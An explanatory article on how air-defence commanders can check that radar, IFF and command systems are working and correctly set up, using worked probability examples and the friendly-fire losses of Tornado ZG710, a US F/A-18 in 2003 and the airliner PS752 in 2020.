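# How commanders can verify that their sensors work and are being used correctly

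## Sensors, command systems and the time to decide

A military command system is the set of computers, displays, radio links and procedures that a commander uses to follow the situation and direct weapons. In air defence, its information comes mostly from radars, equipment that signals aircraft to identify themselves, and data links that carry what other units have detected. The commander almost always sees an aircraft only as a symbol on a screen, with a speed and a label beside it, and may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

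CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes SAGE, a computer network of the late 1950s that took in reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States and showed operators which defences could reach each target. The US Navy began work on a smaller version for ships in 1956. Their successors include the Army's Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's Aegis warships, which in some modes can fire without waiting for a person.

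### From echo to launch

Suppose a friendly fighter is flying home towards a coast defended by a missile battery. The battery's radar sends out a short radio pulse and picks up the echo. The delay gives the aircraft's distance. Radio waves travel 300,000 km a second, so an echo that returns after 400 microseconds has made a round trip to an object 60 km away. The direction of the beam gives the bearing, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar. None of these measurements shows whose aircraft it is. The inventors of radar foresaw this problem immediately, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a study the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the US Congress after the friendly-fire deaths of the 1991 Gulf War.

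A single echo might be a flock of birds or a burst of interference, so the computer waits for several and combines them into a track, which is its running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. The crew then work mostly with the track and no longer see the echoes behind it.

Identification friend or foe, or IFF, helps identify the aircraft a radar is tracking. An interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar's, sends a coded signal. A transponder in a friendly aircraft transmits a reply in all directions, and the battery matches that reply to a track by its bearing. In the Mark XII, the American system in use at the time of the congressional study, the interrogator transmits at 1.03 GHz and the transponder replies at 1.09 GHz. An ordinary reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which makes 2¹² = 4,096 possible replies, enough to tell one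 aircraft from another. A separate encrypted exchange, Mode 4, makes it harder for an enemy to fake a reply or trick a transponder into sending one. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, listed work on the newer Mode 5 among Patriot's upgrades in 2018. With old or new equipment, a valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it is hostile, because the aircraft may be neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder.

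A data link such as Link 16, a radio network on which units share tracks and their own positions, gives the battery information it cannot collect itself. The fighter may be broadcasting its position, or a radar aircraft may have followed it since take-off. But the battery has to trust what other units report, much as artillery gunners, in an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, accept a spotter's identification of a target with no means of confirming it. Networks can also become overloaded. Patriot batteries of that period depended on higher headquarters to declare an aircraft hostile, and in a large battle heavy traffic could delay the answer.

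The display then marks the fighter as friendly, hostile or unknown, and the commander applies the rules of engagement, the orders on when a unit may fire. These rules determine how the commander treats an unknown aircraft. Around an aircraft carrier in wartime, an approaching aircraft that cannot prove itself friendly counts as hostile, since a single attacker could disable the ship. Defenders of a wide area have more layers of defence behind them, so they allow that an unknown aircraft may be friendly. Whether a friendly aircraft survives a missing reply can therefore depend on where it is flying. The crew can correct little after launch. Modern weapons nearly always go where the crew aim them, and friendly fire happens because the crew aimed at the wrong thing.

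### Three questions behind one symbol

A commander who wants to know what an object is may not notice that the answer depends on whether the sensor is working and whether the crew is using it correctly.

Sensor health means that the radar, the interrogator and their connections are currently performing as specified. Healthy equipment can still be used incorrectly. For example, the radar can have the wrong alignment or settings, and the interrogator can hold the wrong codes.

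If the battery sends the fighter its coded question and gets no reply, the aircraft may be an enemy, or it may be a friend whose transponder has failed. It may also be a friend with a working transponder, if the battery has loaded yesterday's codes, because a Mark XII transponder does not reply to an encrypted question that is not valid. The screen shows the same unknown aircraft in all three cases, so a broken transponder or an error in loading the codes can look like evidence about the aircraft's identity.

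After a friendly-fire shootdown, investigators have to work out which of several possible failures caused it. Early in 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, a Czech report that relays the *Wall Street Journal*, says investigators were asking whether the identification equipment had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned routes, and whether the two sides could communicate. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American jet, cited both failed equipment and rushed training.

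The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed past friendly fire incidents and found that very few came exclusively from mechanical malfunction. Almost all involved a deliberate human decision that was mistaken. Equipment failure may still have contributed to some of these incidents. A dead transponder does harm when somebody treats the lack of a reply as evidence of identity, and the resulting incident can correctly be classed as human error.

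### How a fault appears on the screen

Sometimes a fault leaves the crew with no data, and they know it. The radar picture freezes and a warning light comes on, or a link drops out. The loss is serious, but the crew can plan around it by asking another unit for information or holding their fire.

Visibly poor data is more of a nuisance. Tracks jump about, or vanish and come back under new numbers, or one aircraft shows up as two. The crew lose time over it and may ignore a real attacker, but at least they have a reason to doubt what they see.

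The worst case is data that is plausible but wrong, such as a steady track at a sensible height and speed that is in the wrong place or matches no real object. An empty screen can also be wrong, because a radar that has lost sensitivity without warning shows the same blank sky as one with nothing to detect. Engineers call a fault that produces no warning a silent failure. It is dangerous because it gives people no reason to check. Meanwhile, the software ranks the false track as a threat and presents it for engagement, and if the track looks like an incoming missile, the crew have a strong incentive to hurry.

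Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One was a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The other was a US Navy F/A-18, and its loss is one of the clearest public examples of plausible but wrong data. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot over several decades, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. Electromagnetic interference led the radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a battery fired at it. The interceptor, a PAC-3, switches to its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker had no missile to find, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18, which happened to be there. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. If the interference had blanked the radar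 instead, the battery would have had no target to fire at.

### The time available

A ship's radar can detect a missile skimming the waves from roughly 25 km away, because the curve of the Earth hides it beyond that distance. If the missile flies at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, it reaches the ship in 25,000 ÷ 300 = 83 seconds.

The commander does not get 83 seconds. The defending missile has to meet the attacker some way out, and it needs time to fly there. Tracking, identification and launch take their share as well. If R is the range at first detection, v the attacker's speed, d the closest acceptable distance for the intercept, w the defending missile's average speed and t the time for tracking, identification and launch, then

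decision time = (R − d)/v − d/w − t

The figures below are based on an intercept at 5 km and a defending missile that averages 900 m/s. They are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any particular weapon.

| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| First detection at 25 km | 0 | 83 |
| Attacker must not come closer than 5 km | 17 | 67 |
| Defending missile flies 5 km | 6 | 61 |
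| Computer builds a firm track | 10 | 51 |
| Crew identify the object | 20 | 31 |
| Launcher prepares and fires | 5 | 26 |

If the commander plans to fire only one shot, that leaves 26 seconds to decide. To allow time for a second shot, including five seconds to see whether the first has missed, the crew must launch the first earlier, which cuts the decision time to about 12 seconds.

A weakened radar leaves the crew less time to decide. If it detects the same missile at 20 km, they lose 17 seconds. The margin for a single shot drops from 26 seconds to 9, and there is no longer time for a second shot. The screen may look normal, because the missile just appears later. Even the full 26 seconds is too short for a radar test that takes half a minute, so any such test has to happen before the missile appears.

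Figures from combat are of the same order as those in the worked example. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, from a February 2024 CBS broadcast, includes an interview with Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason. He could detect Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles one to two minutes out, and had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. Those missiles fly at about 3,000 miles an hour, more than four times the speed in the worked example, so one to two minutes of warning implies detection at roughly 80 to 160 km. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* makes clear that the choice of weapon has to fit into those seconds too. Another destroyer in the area shot down a cruise missile with its last-resort gun when the missile was a mile away, which at 300 m/s is about five seconds from impact.

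Longer-ranged weapons give crews more time to decide, but this advantage is partly offset because distant objects are harder to identify. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in air-defence training, the crews of the shortest-ranged weapons made the most identification errors. By the time a Vulcan gun could engage a jet, the jet was already very close.

### Who fires, and what a person can still check

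In manual engagement, people identify the target, choose the weapon and fire it, and the computer does little more than display and calculate. As time allows, the crew can compare the track with the raw echoes, repeat the IFF query, call the aircraft by radio or ask a neighbouring unit what its sensors show. In 26 seconds, they might manage one or two of these checks.

In semi-automatic engagement, the software tracks and classifies objects and proposes a target, but the weapon will not fire until an operator authorises it. CNAS and others call this having a human "in the loop". The operator can check the proposal against outside knowledge, such as the flight plan of a returning fighter, but mostly sees the software's conclusion, which is based on the sensors that are in question.

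In automatic engagement, the human is "on the loop", meaning that the system fires unless somebody stops it. A Patriot operator can halt an engagement or abort the missile in flight, but Hawley complains that the mode offers few other chances to influence what the system does. The most useful check is to determine, before any target appears, whether the sensors and the surroundings are suitable for this mode.

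There are good reasons for automatic fire, since ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to work through each step and a mass attack would overwhelm any crew. But a contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was far less to mistake for a target. In Iraq, Patriot operated in crowded airspace. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in thirty days, compared with some 41,000 coalition sorties. Even so, the operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained the crews to trust the software.

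After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a human check before any missile was launched, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. When the false ballistic missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director did not know, or did not remember, that the order would allow a launch.

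CNAS points out that Patriot and Aegis can both revert quickly to human control, which is a fair description of the equipment. Hawley replies, in effect, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated, even if the crew can switch it to manual control. The general who asked for a study of the 2003 losses described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, but Hawley calls this hindsight. To abort it, the crew would have had to work out, while the missile was in the air, that a track their own radar was reporting did not exist.

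## Equipment faults and missing identification replies

A crew with a minute to decide cannot inspect its radar for faults, so the equipment has to do most of the checking itself beforehand. These self-checks, called built-in test, catch many faults but not all. A failure that gave no warning contributed to the loss of the British Tornado in 2003.

### How equipment checks itself

A radar or IFF transponder runs a start-up test when an operator switches it on. The processor writes known values into its memory and reads them back, measures the supply voltages, and feeds known signals through the circuit boards to check the output. The test can be thorough because nobody needs the equipment yet, but it cannot detect a part that fails later.

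Continuous tests run in the gaps between the equipment's ordinary work. They monitor readings such as temperature, transmitted power and errors on data connections, and raise a warning when one leaves its permitted range. An operator who suspects a problem can also start a more thorough test manually. That test usually interrupts normal operation, so a crew who start it at the wrong moment have no radar until it finishes.

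Fault coverage is the share of faults that a test detects, weighted by how often each fault occurs. Designers estimate it by listing the ways each component can fail, then working out or trying on a test bench which of those failures the test would catch. The list leaves out failures nobody has thought of, so the estimate tends to be too high.

Some gaps in sensor coverage are known. DOT&E's report for 2013 described one in the F-35B, the version of the American fighter that lands vertically with the help of a large fan. No sensor warned the pilot of battle damage to the fan before the aircraft switched to vertical flight, when the loads on the accelerating parts could destroy it before the pilot could react. The sensors that monitored the condition of the aircraft's components for maintenance crews might have given some warning, but their hardware and software were not reliable enough for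 a pilot to rely on when landing.

Designers can raise coverage by making a test more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms, which are warnings about equipment that is working. In a live-fire test of the F-35 described in the same report, a ruptured coolant line just below the cockpit leaked 2.2 gallons a minute and fed a sustained fire. A valve that closed at a leak of 2 gallons a minute could have reduced the danger, but DOT&E acknowledged that a detector this sensitive might produce too many false alarms.

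A heartbeat signal is a short message that one unit sends to another at a fixed interval, such as once a second. If several in a row fail to arrive, the receiving unit raises an alarm. This works even when the sender has failed completely, because the alarm comes from a unit that still works. But a heartbeat shows only that the connection and the processor sending it are working, so a radar can keep sending heartbeats on time after its receiver has lost most of its sensitivity.

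Engineers test the receiver by injecting an artificial echo with a known delay and strength. An echo delayed by 400 microseconds should appear on the display at 60 km, and if it does, the receiver, the processor and the display are all working. Real echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so a radar with 41% of its normal sensitivity detects an object at 0.41^¼ = 0.80 of its normal range, for example 80 km instead of 100 km. A strong test echo would still appear on that radar, so the test has to use an echo close to the weakest one that a healthy radar can detect. The software also has to label the echo as a test so that nobody fires at it.

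Even a good injected target does not test the antenna or the transmitter. An end-to-end check sends a real signal through every part, for instance by having the radar find an object at a surveyed position. For an aircraft's IFF, another party's interrogator sends the coded question and checks for a valid reply. Although a failed check does not show which part is to blame, and the check needs a second party with working equipment, it tests the whole system the crew depend on.

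### What a warning is worth

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a sensor has a fault. Its built-in test has 90% coverage, and 5% of tests on working sensors give a false alarm. These numbers are invented, and they are easiest to follow for 10,000 sensors:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Working | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

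Of the 925 sensors that give a warning, 450 are faulty, which is 49%. Of the 9,075 that give none, 50 are faulty, or 0.55%. With p for the chance of a fault, c for the coverage and a for the false-alarm rate, the general formulas are

P(fault, given a warning) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)a)

P(fault, given no warning) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − a))

The phrase "false-positive rate" can cause confusion. In this example, the test gives a false alarm for 5% of working sensors, but 51% of its warnings are false.

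Repeating the test helps confirm a warning. The 450 faulty sensors that gave a warning would give another, but only about 24 of the 475 working ones would if false alarms are random, so a sensor that gives two warnings in a row has a 95% chance of being faulty. Repeating the test helps much less when a sensor has passed, because most of the 50 missed faults are of kinds that the test cannot detect.

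The 0.55% figure also depends on faults not disabling their own warnings. Suppose that 100 of the 500 faults are failures of a power supply that also feeds the warning light, so none of those lights comes on. With 90% coverage of the other 400, the test misses 40 more, so 140 of the 9,165 sensors without a warning are faulty, or 1.5%. That is nearly three times the original figure. If all 500 faults were in the shared power supply, 500 of the 9,525 sensors without a warning would be faulty, or 5.2%. The crew started with a 5% chance of a fault, so a dark warning light would give them no reassurance.

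Better software cannot warn of a power failure, because it loses power too. Engineers usually reverse the logic so that the working power supply holds the warning light off. The light runs from a separate source, so it turns on when that supply fails. A heartbeat signal monitored by another unit works on the same principle.

### False alarms on the F-35

Figures from real equipment can be far worse than those in the example. The F-35 has an automatic system that detects faults and sends codes to maintenance crews. The programme office collected these preliminary figures over the six months to June 2015, when the aircraft was entering service. Block 2 and Block 3 are successive versions of the aircraft's hardware and software.

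| Measure | Requirement | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of detectable faults | 98% | 73% | 85% |
| Flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Flight hours between false alarms about flight safety | 450 | 543 | 170 |
| False alarms for each valid maintenance event | none set | 16 | 1,079 |
| Hours flown, for the false-alarm figures | | 4,886 | 1,360 |

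On the Block 3 aircraft, a false alarm occurred every 11 minutes of flight, while the requirement allowed one every 50 hours. The real rate was higher, because the count excluded any code that supervisors had recognised as false and cancelled.

The ratio of 1,079 to 1 is unreliable because it rests on only about seven valid events. At one false alarm every 0.18 hours, 1,360 hours would produce about 7,600 false alarms, and dividing that by 1,079 gives seven. The Block 2 ratio of 16 to 1 deserves more weight because it rests on about 500 valid events. At that ratio, about 6% of the codes pointed to a real problem, compared with 49% in the invented example.

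Block 3 detected more faults than Block 2 and gave more than three times as many false alarms per hour. A more sensitive test would produce this pattern, but the older Block 1 aircraft did badly on both measures, so immature software may be the better explanation. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, leaned toward this explanation, telling the aviation news service AIN (2015) that the false codes seen on earlier versions should be resolved as the aircraft matured. The figures are more than ten years old and may not describe today's F-35.

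Maintainers at a Florida air base had told visiting members of Congress that the false-positive rate was 80%, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported from a hearing that April. The Navy's acquisition chief told the hearing that false positives were a "very real concern". If the maintainers meant that 80% of the codes were false, one in five was real, which is better than the official Block 2 ratio, but they may have been counting something else.

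More worrying for identification, the equipment group that handles communications, navigation and identification was among the most likely both to raise false alarms and to have faults that the diagnostics missed. Maintainers often ran a built-in test to check whether a fault code was genuine, but this works only if the test does not share the weakness of the diagnostics that produced the code.

The maintenance software could also give the wrong overall status for an aircraft, even when the fault codes were right. Testers found that one part of the software could list an aircraft as fit for its mission while another listed it as unfit, because of errors in the links between fault codes and the functions a mission requires. A single green light on a commander's display depends on similar links.

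### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado GR4A ZG710, the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq, had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a US Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated alongside the US Army, with access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witnesses from both countries. Its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

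Before engine start, the ground crew tested ZG710's IFF and found it working. Following the procedures of the time, they tested only Mode 4, the encrypted mode, and not Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier air-defence missiles also regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft. It reported no problem with ZG710, but that does not prove that it received a valid reply. In the air, the navigator checked at the right times that the IFF switches were in the correct positions. The Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission.

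The Board ruled out both external damage and the navigator switching the equipment off, deliberately or by accident. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure. Investigators had discovered that the cockpit might not display some IFF power failures, so the crew could see correctly set switches and no warning while their transponder was not working. This seems to be the same fault as in the earlier example of a shared power supply, or a very similar one, although the ministry does not describe the wiring.

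Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. The Board also thought the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading. ZG710 kept to the published speeds and heights for returning to the base, but the planners who wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, though it could also fire in self-defence. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had the proper voice and data links. Without those links, the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew who knew that two aircraft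 were returning together, and could see that one was replying to IFF signals, would have had good reason to doubt that the second was a missile.

The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board thought that the missing links to headquarters might have made the codes harder to obtain, and it counted the lack of codes as a contributory factor. A Mode 1 query might have produced a reply and saved the aircraft if only the Mode 4 part of its transponder was faulty, but if the whole transponder had lost power, there would have been no reply in any mode.

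A friendly aircraft that does not reply to IFF would normally be classed as unknown. Patriot's software classed ZG710, a Tornado starting its descent, as a threat because its flight path and lack of an IFF reply met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The programmers had written these criteria to cover the many types of missile in use around the world. The Board said that they should have been "much tauter" and based on what Iraq was known to have.

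The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track, got no answer and had about a minute to decide. According to The Cove, three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft, including the missile's flight. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time teaching them to recognise a false alarm. They fired one missile, within their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track once the Tornado's flight path changed.

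The American and British accounts emphasize different causes. US Central Command blamed the misidentification on a failure of the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF Board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. The British minister, in a statement to Parliament recorded in Hansard (2004), highlighted the failed IFF, the broad criteria, and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

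The British version explains more. The accident would not have happened without the dead transponder, since the Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. But transponders fail, and an air-defence system that can kill a friendly crew whenever one does is badly designed for crowded airspace. Flight International (2004) quoted the ministry as describing "unique circumstances". The combination may have been unique, but the failure to get a valid IFF reply was not, because the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war and in many training exercises before it. Its members were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

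### Two remedies for a silent transponder

After reviewing the Board's findings, the head of RAF Strike Command also recommended that every aircraft complete a challenge-and-response IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that the cockpit warning comes on in all IFF failure modes.

The first is an end-to-end check. It uses the aircraft's own power in flight, its real antennas and the codes it will carry all night, and looking at the switch positions cannot confirm that any of these work. If ZG710's transponder had already failed at take-off, the check would have caught it, and the crew could have turned back or used the procedures for a failed IFF. The check would not have caught a power supply failure on the way home, which is the kind of fault the cockpit warning is meant to catch.

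A warning "in all failure modes" is hard to deliver because engineers can only build warnings for failures they know about. The Board had separately recommended more research into how the Tornado's IFF failed, and the modification would depend on the results. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations.

Neither remedy would have revealed that the battery had no Mode 1 codes. The crew could have discovered this by interrogating a known friendly aircraft in each mode and checking which modes brought a reply. But a crew cut off from its headquarters knows of few such aircraft. The American Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, and it also wanted safe return corridors so that an aircraft's survival would not depend on one electronic reply. Operational testing of a Patriot upgrade that included work on Mode 5 began in 2016. DOT&E listed reducing false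 tracks among the upgrade's other aims.

### What a missing reply proves

If 10% of 1,000 tracks are hostile and hostile aircraft never give a valid reply, all 100 hostile tracks are silent. If 5% of the 900 friendly aircraft also fail to reply, there are 45 more silent tracks, and the chance that a silent track is hostile is 100 ÷ 145 = 69%.

Now suppose that 60% of the friends fail to reply, perhaps because many of them carry yesterday's codes. There are 540 silent friends, and the chance falls to 100 ÷ 640 = 16%. If h is the share of tracks that are hostile and f the share of friends that fail to reply, then

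P(hostile, given no reply) = h / (h + (1 − h)f)

When f reaches 100%, as it does if the battery has no valid codes, the probability that the track is an enemy stays at the original 10%, and the missing reply provides no evidence either way. Whether a silent track is probably an enemy or a friend therefore depends on the current failure rate, which the display doesn't show. Whether a 69% probability would be enough to justify firing depends on how serious each possible mistake would be.

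A battery could estimate f by interrogating aircraft that it knows from other sources to be friendly and counting how many fail to reply. If 2 out of 40 fail, the best estimate is 5%. But with such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%, which would put the chance that a silent track is hostile anywhere from 95% down to 40%. A count like this can reveal a serious problem, such as missing codes, quite quickly, but it can't provide a precise probability.

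Friendly aircraft fail to reply for several reasons, and each needs a different check:

| Cause | How long it lasts | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from several aircraft overlap | Moments | Another interrogation |
| The aircraft's body blocks its antenna | Until it turns | Another interrogation later |
| The crew left the transponder off | Until somebody notices | Check of the switches, or a challenge from a controller |
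| The transponder has lost power | Usually the rest of the flight | Cockpit warning with its own power, or a challenge from a controller |
| The aircraft has the wrong codes | Usually the rest of the flight | Challenge from a unit with the right codes |
| The battery has the wrong codes or none | Until somebody loads them | Battery interrogates a known friend |

Wrong codes are a plausible problem. An F-35 of the 2015 standard used 33 cryptographic keys with various expiry dates, and the software for preparing the keys could not confirm that a set was correct before it went into the aircraft.

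Crews naturally respond to a missing reply by asking again, which is useful only if some of the silent friends have a passing problem. Suppose that of the 45 silent friends in the table, 18 have such a problem and answer the second time, while the other 27 have a dead transponder or the wrong codes. The chance that a track silent twice is hostile rises from 69% to 100 ÷ 127 = 79%. Further queries add nothing, because the remaining 27 friends will never answer. Treating the second silence as independent evidence would wrongly put the probability at 98%, because each silence would multiply the odds that the track is hostile by 20, taking them from 1 to 9 at the start to 400 to 9.

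ZG710's crew were exposed to that mistake. Patriot's software had already used the missing reply in classifying the track as a missile. The operators then interrogated the track, got no answer, and appeared to have two independent findings, a missile symbol and a failed IFF check. With the aircraft's transponder dead, both rested partly on the same fault.

If the check after take-off finds four out of every five faulty transponders, and those aircraft land for repairs, the share of friends that fail to reply drops from 5% to 1%. That leaves 9 silent friends instead of 45, so far fewer crews are at risk. But the probability that a silent track is hostile rises to 100 ÷ 109 = 92%, so an operator has better grounds to fire on it. The few crews whose transponders fail later in the flight are in more danger than before, unless they have a cockpit warning and a procedure to follow.

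All of these results depend on 10% of tracks being hostile. The share was much lower in Iraq, where there were nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. If 5% of those sorties had failed to reply, 2,050 friendly tracks would have been silent, and a silent track picked at random would have been hostile less than 0.5% of the time. Even if only one in a thousand had failed to reply, there would have been 41 silent friendly tracks, and a silent track would have been hostile 18% of the time. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out any anti-radiation missiles and not every sortie passed near a battery. But the Defense Science Board pointed out that with so many flights, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere.

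Ten years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had suggested using IFF replies only to separate friends from unknowns, and then using other evidence, such as an aircraft's type or radar signals, to identify enemies among the unknowns. By that standard, almost the only evidence that ZG710 was a missile was its flight path, and the criteria for a missile's flight path were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.

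## Alignment, settings and coverage

A radar can pass every built-in test and still show an aircraft in the wrong place. The tests check whether the equipment measures correctly, but the displayed position also depends on information that somebody has to supply, such as where the vehicle is parked and which way it faces. A crew can also choose settings that hide the objects they are looking for. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down an airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The only fault Iran has reported with the radar is that the crew had not aligned it with north.

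### Wrong direction and wrong position

A radar measures an object's direction relative to its own vehicle or ship. If the object is 40° to the right of the vehicle's front and the vehicle faces due east (90°), the computer adds the two and displays a compass bearing of 130°. An error in the measured heading therefore shifts every bearing by the same angle. Ranges, heights and speeds stay correct, but the picture rotates around the radar.

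With a bearing error δ, an object at range r appears at the right distance but at the wrong point on a circle around the radar. The radar, the true position and the displayed position form a triangle with two sides of length r and the angle δ between them. Splitting it down the middle gives two right-angled triangles, each with a short side of r sin(δ/2), so

displacement = 2r sin(δ/2)

| Bearing error | Displacement at 10 km | Displacement at 50 km |
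|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.09 km | 0.4 km |
| 1° | 0.17 km | 0.9 km |
| 5° | 0.9 km | 4.4 km |
| 107° | 16 km | 80 km |

An error of 1° hardly matters at close range, but at 50 km it can put one aircraft's symbol where another is flying.

An error in the site's position has a different effect. If the crew enter coordinates 500 metres too far east, the computer draws every object 500 metres too far east, whatever its range. Suppose the crew know the true positions of four aircraft, each 20 km away, and compare the bearings the radar measures with the bearings the computer expects:

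| Direction of the aircraft | North reference wrong by 1.4° | Site entered 500 m too far east |
|---|---|---|
| North | +1.4° | +1.4° |
| East | +1.4° | 0° (range 500 m too long) |
| South | +1.4° | −1.4° |
| West | +1.4° | 0° (range 500 m too short) |

A crew that checked only the aircraft to the north would see the same 1.4° in both cases. They might then adjust the north reference when the coordinates were at fault, and end up with two errors instead of one.

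### Settings and blind areas

Other mistakes make objects disappear from the screen. A radar displays only echoes above a certain strength, and in heavy rain or rough seas a crew may raise that threshold, or turn down the receiver's gain, to remove clutter. If they forget to restore the setting, the radar loses range. The fourth-power rule for lost sensitivity applies here too, so a threshold ten times too high cuts the detection range to 0.1^¼ = 0.56 of normal, and an aircraft that should appear at 100 km appears at 56 km.

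The choice of mode also affects which targets a radar shows. Many radars have a mode that filters out the strong echoes from hills and trees by removing anything with little speed towards or away from the antenna. This mode also removes a hovering helicopter, and it can remove a fast jet flying across the radar's line of sight, because the jet's distance from the radar is barely changing.

Crews sometimes blank a sector, so the radar stops transmitting as its antenna sweeps past a neighbouring unit or part of the ship. If the sector is 30° wide, an aircraft that flies straight across it, entering and leaving 30 km from the radar, is hidden for 2 × 30 × sin 15° = 15.5 km, or 62 seconds at 250 m/s. An aircraft that flies towards the radar down the middle of the sector never appears.

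IFF codes are settings too, and the Patriot battery that lacked Mode 1 codes in 2003 had a working interrogator. Built-in tests are unlikely to catch mistakes like these, because the equipment is working as the crew set it up.

### The loss of flight PS752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American and allied troops, and prepared for a counter-attack. One of the air-defence units around Tehran was an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles. Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 took off from the city's Imam Khomeini airport at 06:12 and was following its normal route when the Tor fired at it less than three minutes later.

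According to Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, in *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), the crew made a mistake when realigning the system with north after the vehicle moved. This added 107° to the bearing of everything on the display. The airliner was south-east of the unit, but the operator saw it to the west-south-west, approaching Tehran from roughly the direction of Iraq.

Accounts of the false bearing differ, partly because some figures describe where the aircraft was and others describe where it was heading:

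| | True | Displayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, as a bearing from the unit | 143° | 250° | 107° |
| Direction of flight, in the Iranian text | 309° | 52° | 103° |
| Direction of flight, on the Iranian map | 309° | 56° | 107° |

Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noticed that the Iranian text gives a course of 52° while the map shows 56°. The map's figure fits an error of 107°, so the 52° is probably a slip or a rough reading. Binnie also described 52° as the bearing from which the airliner seemed to approach, which would mean it came from the north-east. But an aircraft on a course of 52° is coming from the south-west.

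The display was otherwise correct. PS752 was flying within 14° of straight towards the unit, and the screen showed it doing so, but from the wrong direction. The error did not affect the missile's aim either. The Tor's own radar guides the missile, so the error rotates the target and the missile by the same angle and leaves the distance between them unchanged. A crew with this error can therefore hit its target without knowing which direction it came from.

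The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre 25 seconds after detecting it, but recordings indicate that the message did not get through. He classified the target as a threat and fired 20 seconds after the attempted report, without having received an answer. He fired a second missile 30 seconds after the first. Iranian procedure required an operator who could not reach the centre to hold fire.

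Binnie suggests the centre might have realised what was wrong if it had received the message. Military controllers had approved the airliner's engine start about twenty minutes earlier, so somebody in the air-defence network knew it was about to leave. A report of an unexpected aircraft to the south-west, with no sign of the expected one to the south-east, would have been a strong clue.

### What Canada disputes

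Canada, which lost 55 citizens on the flight, set up a team of officials with access to classified intelligence to examine Iran's explanation. The team's report, the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), gives the misalignment as 105°. This is Iran's own revised figure, taken from its final report of March 2021, and not an independent measurement. The revision makes little practical difference, since the false positions implied by the old and new figures are only 350 metres apart at a range of 10 km.

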